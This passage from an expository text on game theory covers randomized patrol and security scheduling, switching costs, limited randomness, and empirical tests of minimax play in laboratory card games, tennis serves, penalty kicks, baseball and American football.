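Paruchuri and colleagues designed the method for planners who don't know the adversary's actions or payoffs, but the guard knows his losses. If he didn't, the fair coin would be a sensible choice, because equal probabilities are the minimax policy when nothing the planner knows distinguishes one option from another. Suppose the guard knows that he loses 3 from a crossing at one gate and 1 at the other, but only the smuggler knows which gate is which. If the guard stands at A with probability p, his worst-case expected loss is the larger of 3(1 − p) and 3p, which is smallest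 at p = 1/2. The coin then limits his expected loss to at most 1.5, whereas always standing at A risks a loss of 3.

Planners usually know more than that. An airport's managers may not know an attacker's plans, but they know which terminal is busiest. Planners can build such knowledge into the random policy that the linear methods start from. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest dropping the randomness requirement in states that the adversary can't attack, and BRLP still works with that change. The guard could likewise replace the fair coin with a 75–25 mixture. However, Paruchuri and colleagues used equal probabilities in all their experiments, and choosing anything else requires some estimate of what each target is worth.

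### Committing to the best visible mixture

Once planners have such estimates for both sides, they can calculate the commitment value directly. Let xᵢ be the probability of patrol i, u(i, j) the defender's payoff if the attacker chooses target j, and w(i, j) the attacker's payoff. For each target j, the defender solves the linear programme

maximise Σᵢ xᵢ u(i, j), subject to Σᵢ xᵢ w(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ xᵢ w(i, k) for every other target k, with Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

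The inequalities make j the attacker's best choice. The defender solves one programme per target and keeps the mixture with the highest defender payoff. The calculation assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers, which the defender can ensure by changing the probabilities slightly.

Suppose a port has one patrol and two warehouses. Stolen medicines would cost the port 5 but are worth 2 to a thief because they are hard to sell. Stolen electronics would cost the insured port 2 and are worth 4 to the thief. The patrol prevents any theft at the warehouse it guards. If it guards the medicines with probability p, the thief expects 2(1 − p) from the medicines and 4p from the electronics. He steals the electronics if p is above 1/3, and the port's expected loss is then 2p, which is about 0.67 when p is just above 1/3.

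The maximin policy does not depend on the thief's preferences. It sets 5(1 − p) = 2p, so p = 5/7 and the loss is 1.43 at either warehouse, more than twice as much.

| Probability of guarding the medicines | Loss if the thief takes electronics | Loss if he takes medicines | Value of the medicines to the thief at which he switches to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.68 | 3.30 | 2.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
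| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.71 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 10.00 |

The best commitment depends on a close estimate of the thief's payoffs. At p = 0.34, he switches to the medicines if they are worth just over 2.06 to him instead of 2, and the port's loss jumps to 3.30. Raising p to 0.40 adds 0.12 to the port's loss if the estimate is right, but keeps him from switching even if the medicines are worth up to a third more to him than estimated. The fair coin, chosen without knowledge of payoffs, happens to do better here than the maximin policy. It loses 1 to this thief and 2.50 in the worst case.

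The thief must also know the probabilities. If he watches for only three nights at p = 0.34, there is a 29% chance that he never sees the patrol visit the medicines, and he may conclude that nobody guards them. Such mistakes can hurt the defender here, although they couldn't hurt a defender who plays the minimax policy in a zero-sum game.

Planners often face several possible kinds of attacker. Suppose the thief might have a buyer for the medicines, making them worth 4 to him and the electronics 2. He would then prefer the medicines unless p is above 2/3. If the chance that he has a buyer is less than 25%, the port should stay near p = 1/3 and accept the occasional theft of medicines. Otherwise it should raise p to just above 2/3, so that either kind of thief goes for the electronics and the loss is 1.33. The calculation grows quickly with more types because the defender has to consider every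 combination of their responses. With three types of attacker and eight targets, there are 512 combinations.

### Airports, flights and harbours

Several American security agencies have used this approach. In *Game Theory for Security* (2012), An and Tambe describe the systems their research group built.

| System | Used for | Status in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport | In use since August 2007 |
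| IRIS | Assigning air marshals to international flights | In use since October 2009 |
| PROTECT | Coast Guard patrols in Boston and New York harbours | In use in Boston since April 2011 |
| GUARDS | Security activities by airport staff across the United States | On trial at one airport |
| TRUSTS | Ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro | On trial |

ARMOR deals with eight terminals that differ in size, passenger numbers and risk. It assigns each type of attacker its own payoffs and computes the best mixture to commit to. The police can overrule it, for example by requiring a checkpoint when the state governor is flying. An and Tambe warn that such requirements can leave only poor schedules to choose from.

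IRIS has to schedule marshals across thousands of flights a day, which makes listing every possible assignment impractical. With only 100 flights and ten marshals taking one flight each, there are 17 trillion different sets of flights they could cover. Each marshal also has to follow a feasible tour, with time to board, fly and leave the aircraft. IRIS uses a faster algorithm that doesn't need the full list of assignments.

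PROTECT uses a quantal response model, in which an attacker is more likely to choose a better target but doesn't always choose the best one. In the usual version, the probability of each target is proportional to exp(λ × payoff), where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. At p = 1/3 the thief is indifferent, so under this model he takes the medicines half the time, and the port loses 2 on average, more than under maximin play. With λ = 2, the port's best p is about 0.52, which gives an expected loss of 1.17.

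The published account contains much less about whether these systems improved security. An and Tambe mention two evaluations of PROTECT, a comparison with schedules made by people and an analysis by a team of mock attackers, but don't give the results of either. They consider people poor at making unpredictable schedules and say that the systems address this problem. Years of use show that agencies could work with the schedules, but not how many attacks the schedules prevented, since attacks are rare and an attacker who gives up leaves no record.

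The results of ticket inspection are easier to measure. The Los Angeles Metro carried about 300,000 riders a day, and one estimate put its losses from unpaid fares at $5.6 million a year. The sheriff's department was testing TRUSTS by running patrols on the schedules it generated and measuring the revenue they recovered. The same officers also look for thieves and terrorists, and these aims can conflict with catching fare evaders because no single schedule is best against all three.

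The commitment calculation also assumes that its inputs are correct. An and Tambe list errors in payoffs, mistakes in carrying out a patrol and uncertainty about the attacker's abilities as open problems. Methods existed for each, but none handled all three together. There was also no formal model of how an attacker's beliefs change as he watches, or of when he decides that more watching isn't worthwhile.

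### When part of a schedule gives away the rest

These models assume the attacker knows the probabilities but not today's draw. An attacker who watches the start of a shift before choosing a target knows more than this, so a schedule can visit each place with the right frequency and still be easy to exploit.

Suppose the guard now works an early and a late shift, and the smuggler can watch the early shift before choosing a gate for the late one. The guard draws his early position with the minimax probabilities. For the late shift, he stays where he is with probability c and otherwise draws again with the same probabilities. He is at A in three-quarters of late shifts whatever c is, so someone who only counted positions would find nothing wrong.

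| Probability of staying put (c) | Entropy of the late position, given the early one (bits) | Expected loss in the late shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 |

The smuggler uses whichever gate he sees unguarded. The guard's expected loss is 0.75(1 + c), so it is twice as high if he always stays put as it is at c = 0. The second column measures the information that leaks. At c = 0.2, the entropy of the late position is only 3% lower, but the expected loss is 20% higher, because much of the damage occurs on the few nights when the smuggler sees gate A unguarded.

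Avoiding repeats also gives the smuggler information. Suppose the guard always moves from B to A, and moves from A to B a third of the time. He is still at A for three-quarters of late shifts, but his expected loss is 1. To keep the loss at 0.75, he must be at A with probability 3/4 in the late shift, regardless of what the smuggler saw earlier.

Real patrols can't always do that. A guard who needs an hour to walk between gates is likely to be near the gate where someone last saw him, and an air marshal who flies out has to come back on one of a few flights. Paruchuri and colleagues include the current position in the state when planning, so their method at least counts only the uncertainty that remains after the adversary has seen that position. Adding up the entropy of each position separately would count the late shift at 0.81 bits even when it is completely predictable.

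Some correlation between patrols is still worth having, because the extra coverage can outweigh what a smuggler learns about one patrol from seeing the other. Suppose two patrols cover three gates and never share one. Each gate is unguarded a third of the time, and a smuggler who sees one patrol at A knows that B is unguarded half the time. If the patrols chose their gates independently, they would sometimes choose the same one. Each gate would then be unguarded four-ninths of the time, and B would be unguarded two-thirds of the time once the smuggler had seen one patrol at A.

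## When switching or randomness is costly

The minimax policy has the guard draw a gate at random each night, independently of earlier nights, and assumes that neither changing gates nor randomizing adds to his loss. With probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, he changes gates on 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 37.5% of nights. If each change adds c to his loss, perhaps because both gates are unguarded while he walks between them, his expected loss is 0.75 + 0.375c a night. Always standing at A requires no changes and loses at most 1 a night, so it is the better policy when c exceeds 2/3.

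The guard could also change gates less often while keeping the same overall frequencies. If he stays at his current gate with probability r and otherwise draws again, as in the two-shift example, he changes gates on a fraction 0.375(1 − r) of nights, but a smuggler who knows his last gate can raise the average loss from crossings to 0.75(1 + r). The table shows total losses for c = 0.5.

| Guard's policy | Changes per night | Loss if the smuggler doesn't know the last gate | Loss if he does |
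|---|---|---|---|
| Draw every night (r = 0) | 0.375 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| r = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 1.22 |
| Always A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Staying put helps only if the smuggler doesn't find out where the guard was, and a smuggler who tried a gate last night learns this from the result. Against such a smuggler, staying put more often helps only if c is above 2, and in that case always standing at A is much better.

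### Policies that depend on the last action

Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2021), in *Repeated Games with Switching Costs*, study this problem for any finite zero-sum game. If the player moves from action k to action j while the opponent takes action i, the player's loss for the round is

a(i, j) + c s(k, j),

where a is the loss in the original game, s gives the relative cost of each change, and c scales all the switching costs together. The opponent gains whatever the player loses, and the payoff is the long-run average. This is a stochastic game whose state is the player's last action. Because the opponent has no influence on the state, the player has an optimal policy that depends on the last action alone.

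Such a policy needs a separate mixture for each possible previous action. A simpler policy uses the same mixture in every round, as some computer-security applications require. With 50 actions, we then have to set only 49 probabilities instead of 2,450.

Tsodikovich and colleagues prove that the simpler kind is enough when each player has two actions. The guard's best policy is then either the minimax mixture or the single action with the best worst case. The cost of a move is the same whatever the smuggler does, so it doesn't affect which gate the smuggler prefers. At each gate, the guard's best choice is therefore either the 75–25 mixture or a fixed choice of gate. The only policies of this kind that make real use of the last action would have him always leave one gate and randomise at the other. But if moving from A to B is always worth the cost, staying at B once he is there is even more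 worthwhile, so he has no reason to randomise.

With three actions, basing the next choice on the last action can reduce losses. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors wins or loses 1 per round and pays 1.5 for each change of action. Choosing evenly at random means changing two-thirds of the time, for an average loss of 1 a round. Never changing also loses 1 a round. A player who has just played rock can instead repeat it with probability 2/3 and otherwise play scissors. Paper beats a repeated rock but loses to scissors, so the player loses only 1/3 a round in the game. Switching costs add 0.5, for a total loss of 0.83 a round.

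The best policy changes only at certain values of c. Between those values, the average loss rises linearly with c and the same policy stays optimal, so a rough estimate of c is usually enough.

### How much a fixed mixture loses

In another example, a defender hides in one of three places while an attacker searches one. The defender loses 1, 2 or 3 if found, depending on the place, and every change of place costs c. Without switching costs, the best probabilities are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. They remain best until c reaches 0.71. Between 0.71 and 0.78, the defender should stop moving from the first place to the third, and above 0.78 he should stay in the first place forever. A defender restricted to a fixed mixture should keep the original probabilities until c is 0.76 and then never move. The restriction costs him at most 0.006 a round. (Tsodikovich and colleagues print a maximum of 37/2088,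 about 0.018, but their own formulas for the two policies give the lower figure.)

The difference can be much larger if the switching cost depends on the direction of the move. Suppose four numbered posts stand in a ring. Staying put or moving one post clockwise is free, while any other move adds c to the player's loss. The player also loses 1 whenever the opponent correctly guesses whether the post is odd or even. A player who stays or moves one post clockwise with equal probability loses 0.5 a round on average, with no switching cost. Knowing the last post doesn't help the opponent, since odd and even remain equally likely. A fixed mixture sometimes draws a move that adds c, so if c is high, the best fixed policy is to stay at one post and lose 1 a round.

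Tsodikovich and colleagues also give general bounds. Scale the losses in the original game to lie between 0 and 1, and let v be the lowest average loss a player can guarantee with any policy and ṽ the lowest with a fixed mixture. If every change costs the same in both directions, then

ṽ − v ≤ (1 − v)/2 + cM/4,

where M is the highest average of s that any fixed mixture can produce. If the two directions differ by up to D, the bound rises by cD/4.

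The proof first shows that after some action j, the player must have a mixture y whose expected loss, including switching costs, is at most v. Otherwise, the opponent could push the average above v. The simple policy plays j half the time and draws from y the other half. The bound on y's loss limits half of the total to v/2, and the proof uses the worst case for the rest.

In the hiding game at c = 0.76, this bound allows a difference of 1.13, nearly 200 times the true one. A second bound uses the two thresholds between which a fixed mixture might not be optimal. The two kinds of policy do equally well at the thresholds. Between them, v can't fall below the straight line joining its values at the thresholds, because it is a concave function of c. The best fixed mixture loses no more than the better of "keep the original mixture" and "never move". In the hiding game, this bound gives exactly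 0.006. The player has to know both thresholds to use it, but Tsodikovich and colleagues have an efficient method for finding only the lower one.

The loss may also depend in any way on the previous action and both players' current actions. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and savings are measured from the maximum loss of 1, the best fixed mixture always achieves at least a quarter of the best possible saving, so 1 − ṽ ≥ (1 − v)/4. In one game with five actions, it achieves exactly a quarter.

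### The one-shot formulation

Liuzzi, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Computing mixed strategies equilibria in presence of switching costs*, look only for fixed mixtures. One of their examples is a guard who checks five locations. An ordinary minimax policy may send him on a walk of length six from A to E when B is much closer. They assume that the player draws independently each round, so that past actions tell the opponent nothing about the next one, and choose a mixture x to

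minimise α × (worst-case loss) + (1 − α) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j) xᵢ xⱼ.

The double sum is the average switching cost. The weight α corresponds to c = (1 − α)/α, so the guard's threshold of 2/3 is equivalent to α = 0.6.

The switching term makes the problem much harder than ordinary minimax play. Always standing at A or always standing at B has no switching cost, but mixing the two does. At c = 2/3, the guard loses 1 with either the 75–25 mixture or always A, but 1.02 if he stands at A seven-eighths of the time, halfway between those policies. A solver may therefore settle on one policy when a very different one is better. Liuzzi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, although it is easy at α = 0 and α = 1.

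In their tests, leading commercial solvers could not find a proven optimum for some problems with only 50 actions. Their own method divides the possible mixtures into boxes, uses linear programming to find a lower bound on the loss in each, and discards boxes that can't contain the best mixture. Spending more time shrinking each box made the search much faster, because the number of boxes then grew slowly.

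Liuzzi and colleagues suggest using switching costs to model other delays too. If an action leaves the player unable to act for the next k rounds, a modeler can immediately subtract k times the player's average payoff. This approximation avoids the need to plan k rounds ahead.

### A limited supply of random bits

Even if the guard can change gates without penalty, he needs a source of random numbers. His minimax mixture has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so he uses 0.811n bits over n nights. Suppose he has only half that many. If he spreads them evenly, the best mixture they allow puts him at A 91.9% of the time, and he loses an average of 0.919 a night to a smuggler who uses B. He does better by using the 75–25 mixture every other night and standing at A on the rest, which limits his average loss to (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875 a night, even if the smuggler knows which nights are which.

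*Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) has a theorem which shows that the guard can't guarantee less than 0.875. The theorem applies to a finite zero-sum game that lasts n rounds, in which both players see all past actions. The first player's policy may have a strategic entropy of at most h bits, meaning that the whole sequence of play has at most h bits of entropy whatever the opponent does. The opponent knows the policy and has no entropy limit.

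Let U(γ) be the highest payoff the player can guarantee in a single round with a mixture of at most γ bits. Let cav U be the lowest concave function that is nowhere below U. Where the graph of U sags, cav U bridges the gap with a straight line, which corresponds to dividing the rounds between two mixtures. If W is the highest average payoff the player can guarantee over n rounds, then

cav U(h/n) − (v − v₀)/n ≤ W ≤ cav U(h/n),

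where v is the value of the game and v₀ is the most a single fixed action guarantees. For the guard, v − v₀ is 0.25. With half the usual randomness, the lowest average loss he can guarantee over 100 nights is therefore between 0.875 and 0.8775.

The upper limit on W comes from an opponent who best-responds in each round to the player's current probabilities.

1. If those probabilities have entropy γ, the player expects at most U(γ) in that round, which is at most cav U(γ).
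2. The entropies of the separate rounds, averaged over possible histories, add up to at most h.
3. For a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average, so the player's average payoff is at most cav U(h/n).

The theorem establishes only what the first player can guarantee, because a game with limited randomness may have no value. The minimax theorem does not apply to such a game, since choosing at random between two permitted policies can exceed the entropy limit.

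Limited memory has a similar effect. If a player chooses at random among deterministic programs with m internal states, the strategic entropy is at most of order m log m, because the number of different programs is limited. If m log m grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the player can guarantee no more in the long run than a single fixed action would.

### Making the right odds from a biased coin

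Neyman and Okada let the player choose any probabilities within the entropy limit. In practice, a source of randomness has its own probabilities, which may not be the ones the player needs. *How to play with a biased coin?* (Gossner and Vieille, 2002) studies a player whose only source of randomness is a private signal X, such as a coin toss, in each round. The signals are independent and share a known distribution. The player must use a deterministic rule to choose actions based on these signals and past play, while the opponent can randomise freely.

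They prove that, as the game gets longer, the highest average payoff the player can guarantee approaches cav U(H(X)), where H(X) is the entropy of one signal. A coin with the wrong bias is therefore as useful as any other source with the same entropy.

In matching pennies, for example, the player wins 1 if the two coins match and 0 otherwise. With h bits of randomness a round, for h up to 1, the player can guarantee h/2. A coin that lands heads 11% of the time, flipped once a round, supplies 0.5 bits, so the player can guarantee 0.25. Playing whatever the coin shows would guarantee only 0.11.

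Valizadeh and Gohari's *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) gives a simpler proof of what the player can achieve. The proof divides the game into long blocks, and the player uses the signals from one block to choose all the actions in the next. If the signals have more entropy than the intended actions, a standard result in information theory provides a rule that converts the signals into those actions with an error that vanishes as the blocks get longer. Nothing the opponent saw in earlier blocks helps predict the current one. The player has no signals to use in the first block, but that block's effect on the average disappears over many blocks.

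Working in blocks also saves randomness. A guard with a fair coin can favor gate A by 3 to 1 by tossing once, going to A on heads, and tossing again on tails to decide between the gates. This takes an average of 1.5 tosses a night. With long blocks, he needs an average of slightly more than 0.811.

Valizadeh and Gohari also allow some of the signals to leak. If the opponent sees a related signal Y in each round, the player can still guarantee cav U(H(X | Y)), where H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. The player doesn't need to know which signals leaked. With one fair toss a night, the smuggler could see 18% of the tosses and the guard would still have the 0.811 bits he needs. *The controlled biased coin problem* (2011) extends the theory to signals whose odds depend on the player's own action, as they would if the guard drew his randomness from the traffic at his gate.

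### Matching pennies with too few random bits

In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) analyze n rounds of matching pennies, where the winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1. If one player has fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits, the other has a deterministic policy that wins an average of at least γ per round. A player with 60 random bits for 100 rounds therefore expects to lose at least 40 in total against that policy.

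The opponent's winning policy lists what the first player would do with each possible set of random bits, which gives at most 2^(n(1 − γ)) candidates. In each round, it predicts the action that most of the remaining candidates would take, then crosses off the candidates that were wrong. A wrong prediction loses 1 but removes at least half of the remaining candidates. Budinich and Fortnow track the opponent's winnings minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates left. This quantity starts at −n(1 − γ) or higher and rises by at least 1 per round on average, so its expected final value is at least nγ. The logarithm is never negative, so the expected winnings are also at least nγ.

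They also show that the game has a γ-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than γ a round by changing policy, if and only if both players have n(1 − γ) random bits. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that the bound on losses for players with n(1 − γ) random bits also holds for any policy with that much entropy.

If future payoffs count for less than present ones, a player needs only a limited number of random bits, even in an endless game. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a player who randomises for the first 917 rounds and then becomes completely predictable loses less than 0.01 in total discounted payoff.

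### Pseudorandom numbers as a substitute

The opponent in that proof needs enormous computing power, since sixty random bits already allow about 10¹⁸ candidates. A player can take advantage of this by using a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that turns a short random seed into a much longer sequence. No efficient test can distinguish a cryptographic generator's output from a truly random sequence.

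Budinich and Fortnow prove that this works if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. When both players' computing time can grow only as some power of n, near-equilibria with n^δ random bits exist for every δ above zero and large enough n if and only if one-way functions exist. With δ = 1/2, for instance, a million rounds would need 1,000 random bits. Cryptographers generally believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also doesn't give the seed length needed for a particular match.

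If an efficient opponent could win noticeably more than half the rounds against the generator, simulating the match would efficiently distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. Without one-way functions, no such generators exist, so each player could predict the other's next action better than chance.

A generator doesn't create entropy, so Neyman and Okada's limit still applies against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the guard uses a 128-bit seed for 10,000 nights, he has 0.0128 bits of entropy a night, and no policy with so little entropy can guarantee an average loss below 0.996 against such an opponent. A smuggler who could test every seed would need the guard's positions on roughly 160 nights to find the right one, and could then use the unguarded gate every night. The guard would then lose an average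 of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 a night, more than if he had always stood at A. Against a smuggler who can't break the generator, he loses about 0.75 a night.

A player with more computing time than the opponent can manage with even fewer random bits. Budinich and Fortnow show that if the opponent's computing time is at most n^k for a fixed k, the player needs only M log n random bits, where M depends on k. Their result relies on a second unproven assumption, that some problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved by circuits much smaller than exponential size. With logarithms to base 2, the random bits have only n^M possible values, so an opponent with enough time could check them all. The player therefore must know in advance roughly how much computing time the opponent has.

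## How predictable people and language models are

The players in the last section knew the right probabilities and lacked only random bits. People usually have to judge the probabilities by feel and also try to be unpredictable without dice. Researchers have measured how well people do this in card games and professional sport by testing two predictions of minimax theory.

One prediction is that every action a player uses should succeed equally often. For example, if the smuggler uses the minimax mixture, the guard's average loss is the same at either gate, while any other mixture makes one gate better for the guard. Unequal success rates for one player therefore suggest that the other player's mixture is wrong and that the first player is missing a chance to exploit it. The other prediction is that choices are serially independent, so a player's past moves don't help anyone guess the next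 one.

### A card game in the laboratory

O'Neill (1987), in *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, had 25 pairs of people play a simple card game 105 times for a nickel a round. Each player chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player won if both chose the joker or if they chose different number cards, and the second player won otherwise. Under the minimax policy, each player chooses the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time.

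On average, the players chose cards and won rounds almost exactly as often as the theory predicts, but individuals varied more than it allows. Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalyzed the same data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found strong serial correlation in the players' choices. Several players' choices also depended on what their opponents had done earlier, and nobody's play moved closer to minimax with experience. These patterns were not visible in the averages. Similarly, a player who strictly alternates heads and tails chooses each exactly half the time but is completely predictable.

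Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, tested each of the 50 players separately. They rejected equal win rates for 10 players and serial independence for 15 at the 5% level, where a true hypothesis fails one test in twenty. Of those 15, 13 switched between the joker and the number cards too often.

Opponents often failed to exploit large errors. In one pair, the second player chose the joker in 76 of the 105 rounds. The first player would have won all 76 by always choosing the joker, but chose it only 35 times and won 44 rounds.

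### Tennis serves

Professional athletes have more practice and stronger incentives. Walker and Wooders studied first serves in ten men's tennis matches, mostly finals of major tournaments. They treated each serve as a game in which the server aims left or right while the receiver guesses a side. The payoffs depend on who is serving and from which side of the court, so each match contains four such games. The researchers could see the direction of each serve and who won the point, but not what the receiver guessed.

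Over 3,026 serves, servers won 64% of points when they served left and 65% when they served right. A test rejected equal win rates in only one of the 40 games, fewer than the two or so rejections expected by chance. But the players changed direction more often than random play would produce. Tests rejected serial independence in five games, and a joint test of all 40 rejected it with a p-value of 0.001.

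### What small samples can miss

Each of those 40 games had only about 76 serves. If a server splits 76 serves evenly and wins 65% of points, the two win rates typically differ by about 11 percentage points by chance, so a test of one game will rarely detect a real difference much smaller than 20 points.

Pooling the games makes errors easier to detect, but small ones still usually go undetected. In Walker and Wooders' hypothetical example of a typical game, the receiver should guess left two-thirds of the time, which holds the server to a 65% win rate whichever way he serves. If every receiver guessed left only half the time, the server could win 68.5% of points by always serving left, and their joint test would detect the error 58% of the time. If receivers guessed left 60% of the time, the server could still win 66.4%, but the same test would reject equal win rates only 8.5% of the time,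 according to *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023). That is hardly more often than if the receivers made no error.

Gauriot and his co-authors had far more data, with 465,262 serves that a ball-tracking system recorded in 3,172 matches between 2005 and 2009. The table shows their results for first serves.

| Server and side of the court | First serves | Points won serving left | Points won serving right |
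|---|---|---|---|
| Men, right side | 118,843 | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Men, left side | 107,455 | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| Women, right side | 57,978 | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| Women, left side | 52,908 | 56.6% | 56.0% |

They also needed a new test, because one of Walker and Wooders's tests would reject equal win rates in a sample this large even if the rates were exactly equal. The new test includes a random draw, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal win rates at the 5% level in only one run for men's first serves, but in 45% of runs for women's. The women's win rates fitted the theory when the receiver ranked in the top half of the sample, but clearly did not when she ranked lower.

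Gauriot and colleagues suggest that this is because men serve faster. A man who guesses badly loses so many points that he may never reach the top tournaments, while a woman can make up for a bad guess later in the rally.

The larger sample also confirmed that both men and women change serve direction too often. If a player serves right half the time overall, the estimated chance that a serve to the right is followed by another is about 42% for a man and 34% for a woman. Higher-ranked men did this less, but rank made no difference among women. In Walker and Wooders' made-up game, a man with this habit who otherwise served in the minimax proportions would win about 64.1% of points against a receiver who exploited it, instead of 65%. Either player would find it hard to notice a difference of less than one point in a hundred.

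### A much larger estimate for tennis

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a different conclusion about the best male players. The researchers count serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction, and let the chance of winning depend on the score and on where the last two first serves went. With these changes, they reject the hypothesis that win rates are equal across serve directions for most of the elite players they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic.

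They then calculated a best response for each server, which would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. A service game lasts at least four points, so a small advantage on each point adds up. Raising a server's chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

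Even so, the estimated gains are very large. To match them with the same chance on every point, Nadal would have to win about 71% of points instead of about 59%. The calculation assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving as before, but the best response is deterministic, and Anderson and colleagues don't recommend it because they expect that a receiver would eventually learn it. They also calculated mixed policies that would be harder to detect, and report that these still raise the server's chances significantly.

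In their model, serial dependence can also be consistent with minimax play. A server may be more accurate when he repeats a serve, or a receiver may return a repeated serve better. In either case the payoffs depend on earlier serves, so a minimax policy would too.

### Penalty kicks

Penalty kicks in soccer also fit the theory fairly well, but the samples are small. In one of the two main studies that Gauriot and colleagues summarise, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) collected all 459 penalties from the top French and Italian leagues over three years. As their model predicted, kickers aimed for the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there. Among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, a test at the 10% level rejected equal scoring rates for five, compared with about three expected by chance.

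Palacios-Huerta (2003) used 1,417 penalty kicks and focused on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 penalties each. The study rejected equal scoring rates for left and right at the 5% level for only two kickers. However, a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, and the optimal mix of left and right depends on both players. Pooling kicks against different goalkeepers ignores this, whereas a tennis match provides dozens of serves between the same two people.

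### What predictability costs in baseball and American football

Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, looked for sports with enough data to detect smaller errors. They analysed 3.1 million baseball pitches from 2002 to 2006 and 127,885 American football plays from 2001 to 2005.

In baseball, a pitcher chooses between fastballs and slower or curving pitches. Kovash and Levitt measured batters' success by OPS, a standard statistic that they score as 0 for an out, 1 for a walk, 2 for a single and up to 5 for a home run. Batters averaged 0.753 when their turn ended on a fastball and 0.620 when it ended on another pitch. Part of the gap exists because pitchers throw more fastballs when they are behind in the count of balls and strikes. But batters still did better against fastballs when Kovash and Levitt compared pitches by the same pitcher to the same batter at the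 same count.

Kovash and Levitt estimate that a team that cut its share of fastballs by 10 percentage points would concede about 15 fewer runs a season, or 2%. This is an upper limit, because batters would adjust. Pitchers also avoid repeating the same type of pitch. Another fastball is 4.1 percentage points less likely after a fastball than after a different pitch, even when the batter has seen the same earlier pitches in a different order. Kovash and Levitt estimate that exploiting this pattern would be worth 10 to 15 runs a year to a team.

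In football, the attacking team chooses whether to run with the ball or pass it. With controls for the teams and the state of the game, a pass gained 0.075 more expected points than a run, so teams ran too often or defences prepared for too few passes. Raising the share of passes from 56% to 70% would add at most 0.63 points a game.

Teams also alternated too much. They were 10 percentage points less likely to pass after a pass than after a run, and the gap rose to 14.5 points when the previous play had gone badly. Kovash and Levitt calculate that a defence could use this pattern to save 10.8 yards a game, which is worth about one point a game, or half a win over a 16-game season. They assume that each kind of play gains 4.5 yards on average, 2.25 yards if the defence is certain it is coming, and 6.75 yards if the defence is certain of the other kind.

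That estimate looks too high. If the effect is linear in the defence's expectations, as they assume, a defence that correctly expects 60% runs concedes 4.05 yards on a run and 4.95 on a pass. They use 3.6 and 5.4, which doubles the saving. The 10-point gap is between plays after a pass and plays after a run, so each group is only about 5 points from the average. With both corrections, the defence saves about 1.4 yards a game. The baseball figure has a similar weakness, because a batter who expects fewer fastballs is less ready for the ones that come.

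Kovash and Levitt estimate that correcting these errors would gain a baseball team up to two wins a season and a football team more than half a win. The evidence that the patterns exist is strong because the samples are large, but the estimates of additional wins depend on rough assumptions about how opponents would respond.

### Does professional skill carry over?

Laboratory players usually fail both tests, while professionals often pass the test of equal success rates. Practice, stakes and talent could explain the difference, but so could the small samples in many sports studies. Testing professionals in the laboratory is one way to find out.

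Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2008 that professional soccer players followed minimax policies in two abstract games, including O'Neill's. Levitt, List and Reiley later could not reproduce the result with soccer professionals or world-class poker players, and Wooders argued in 2010 that the original data were inconsistent with minimax play. There is therefore little reliable evidence that the skill carries over from players' own games to abstract ones. The tennis results suggest that the skill is real but narrow, since the men whose win rates closely fit the theory still change direction too often.

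### Habits that lose almost every round

A player can sometimes exploit an opponent's habits without knowing the game well. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) study a player who sees the opponent's moves but doesn't see who wins or know the rules for winning. The game is symmetric, each round ends in a win, a loss or a tie, and every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example.

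Suppose the opponent always plays whatever would have beaten the player's last move. The player tries rock, paper and scissors in turn, and the opponent replies with paper, scissors and rock. The player now knows what beats each action and can predict the opponent's next move, because that move depends only on the player's last one. After playing rock, the player expects paper and plays scissors, and can keep winning this way forever.

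The table shows how many rounds the player may fail to win against three habits, in a game with n actions.

| Opponent's habit | Rounds not won, at most | In rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the player's last move | n + 1 | 4 |
| Beats the move the player has used least, as if it were overdue | 3n − 1 | 8 |
| Repeats a move after a win, and otherwise takes the next in a fixed order | 2n² − 2n + 1 | 13 |

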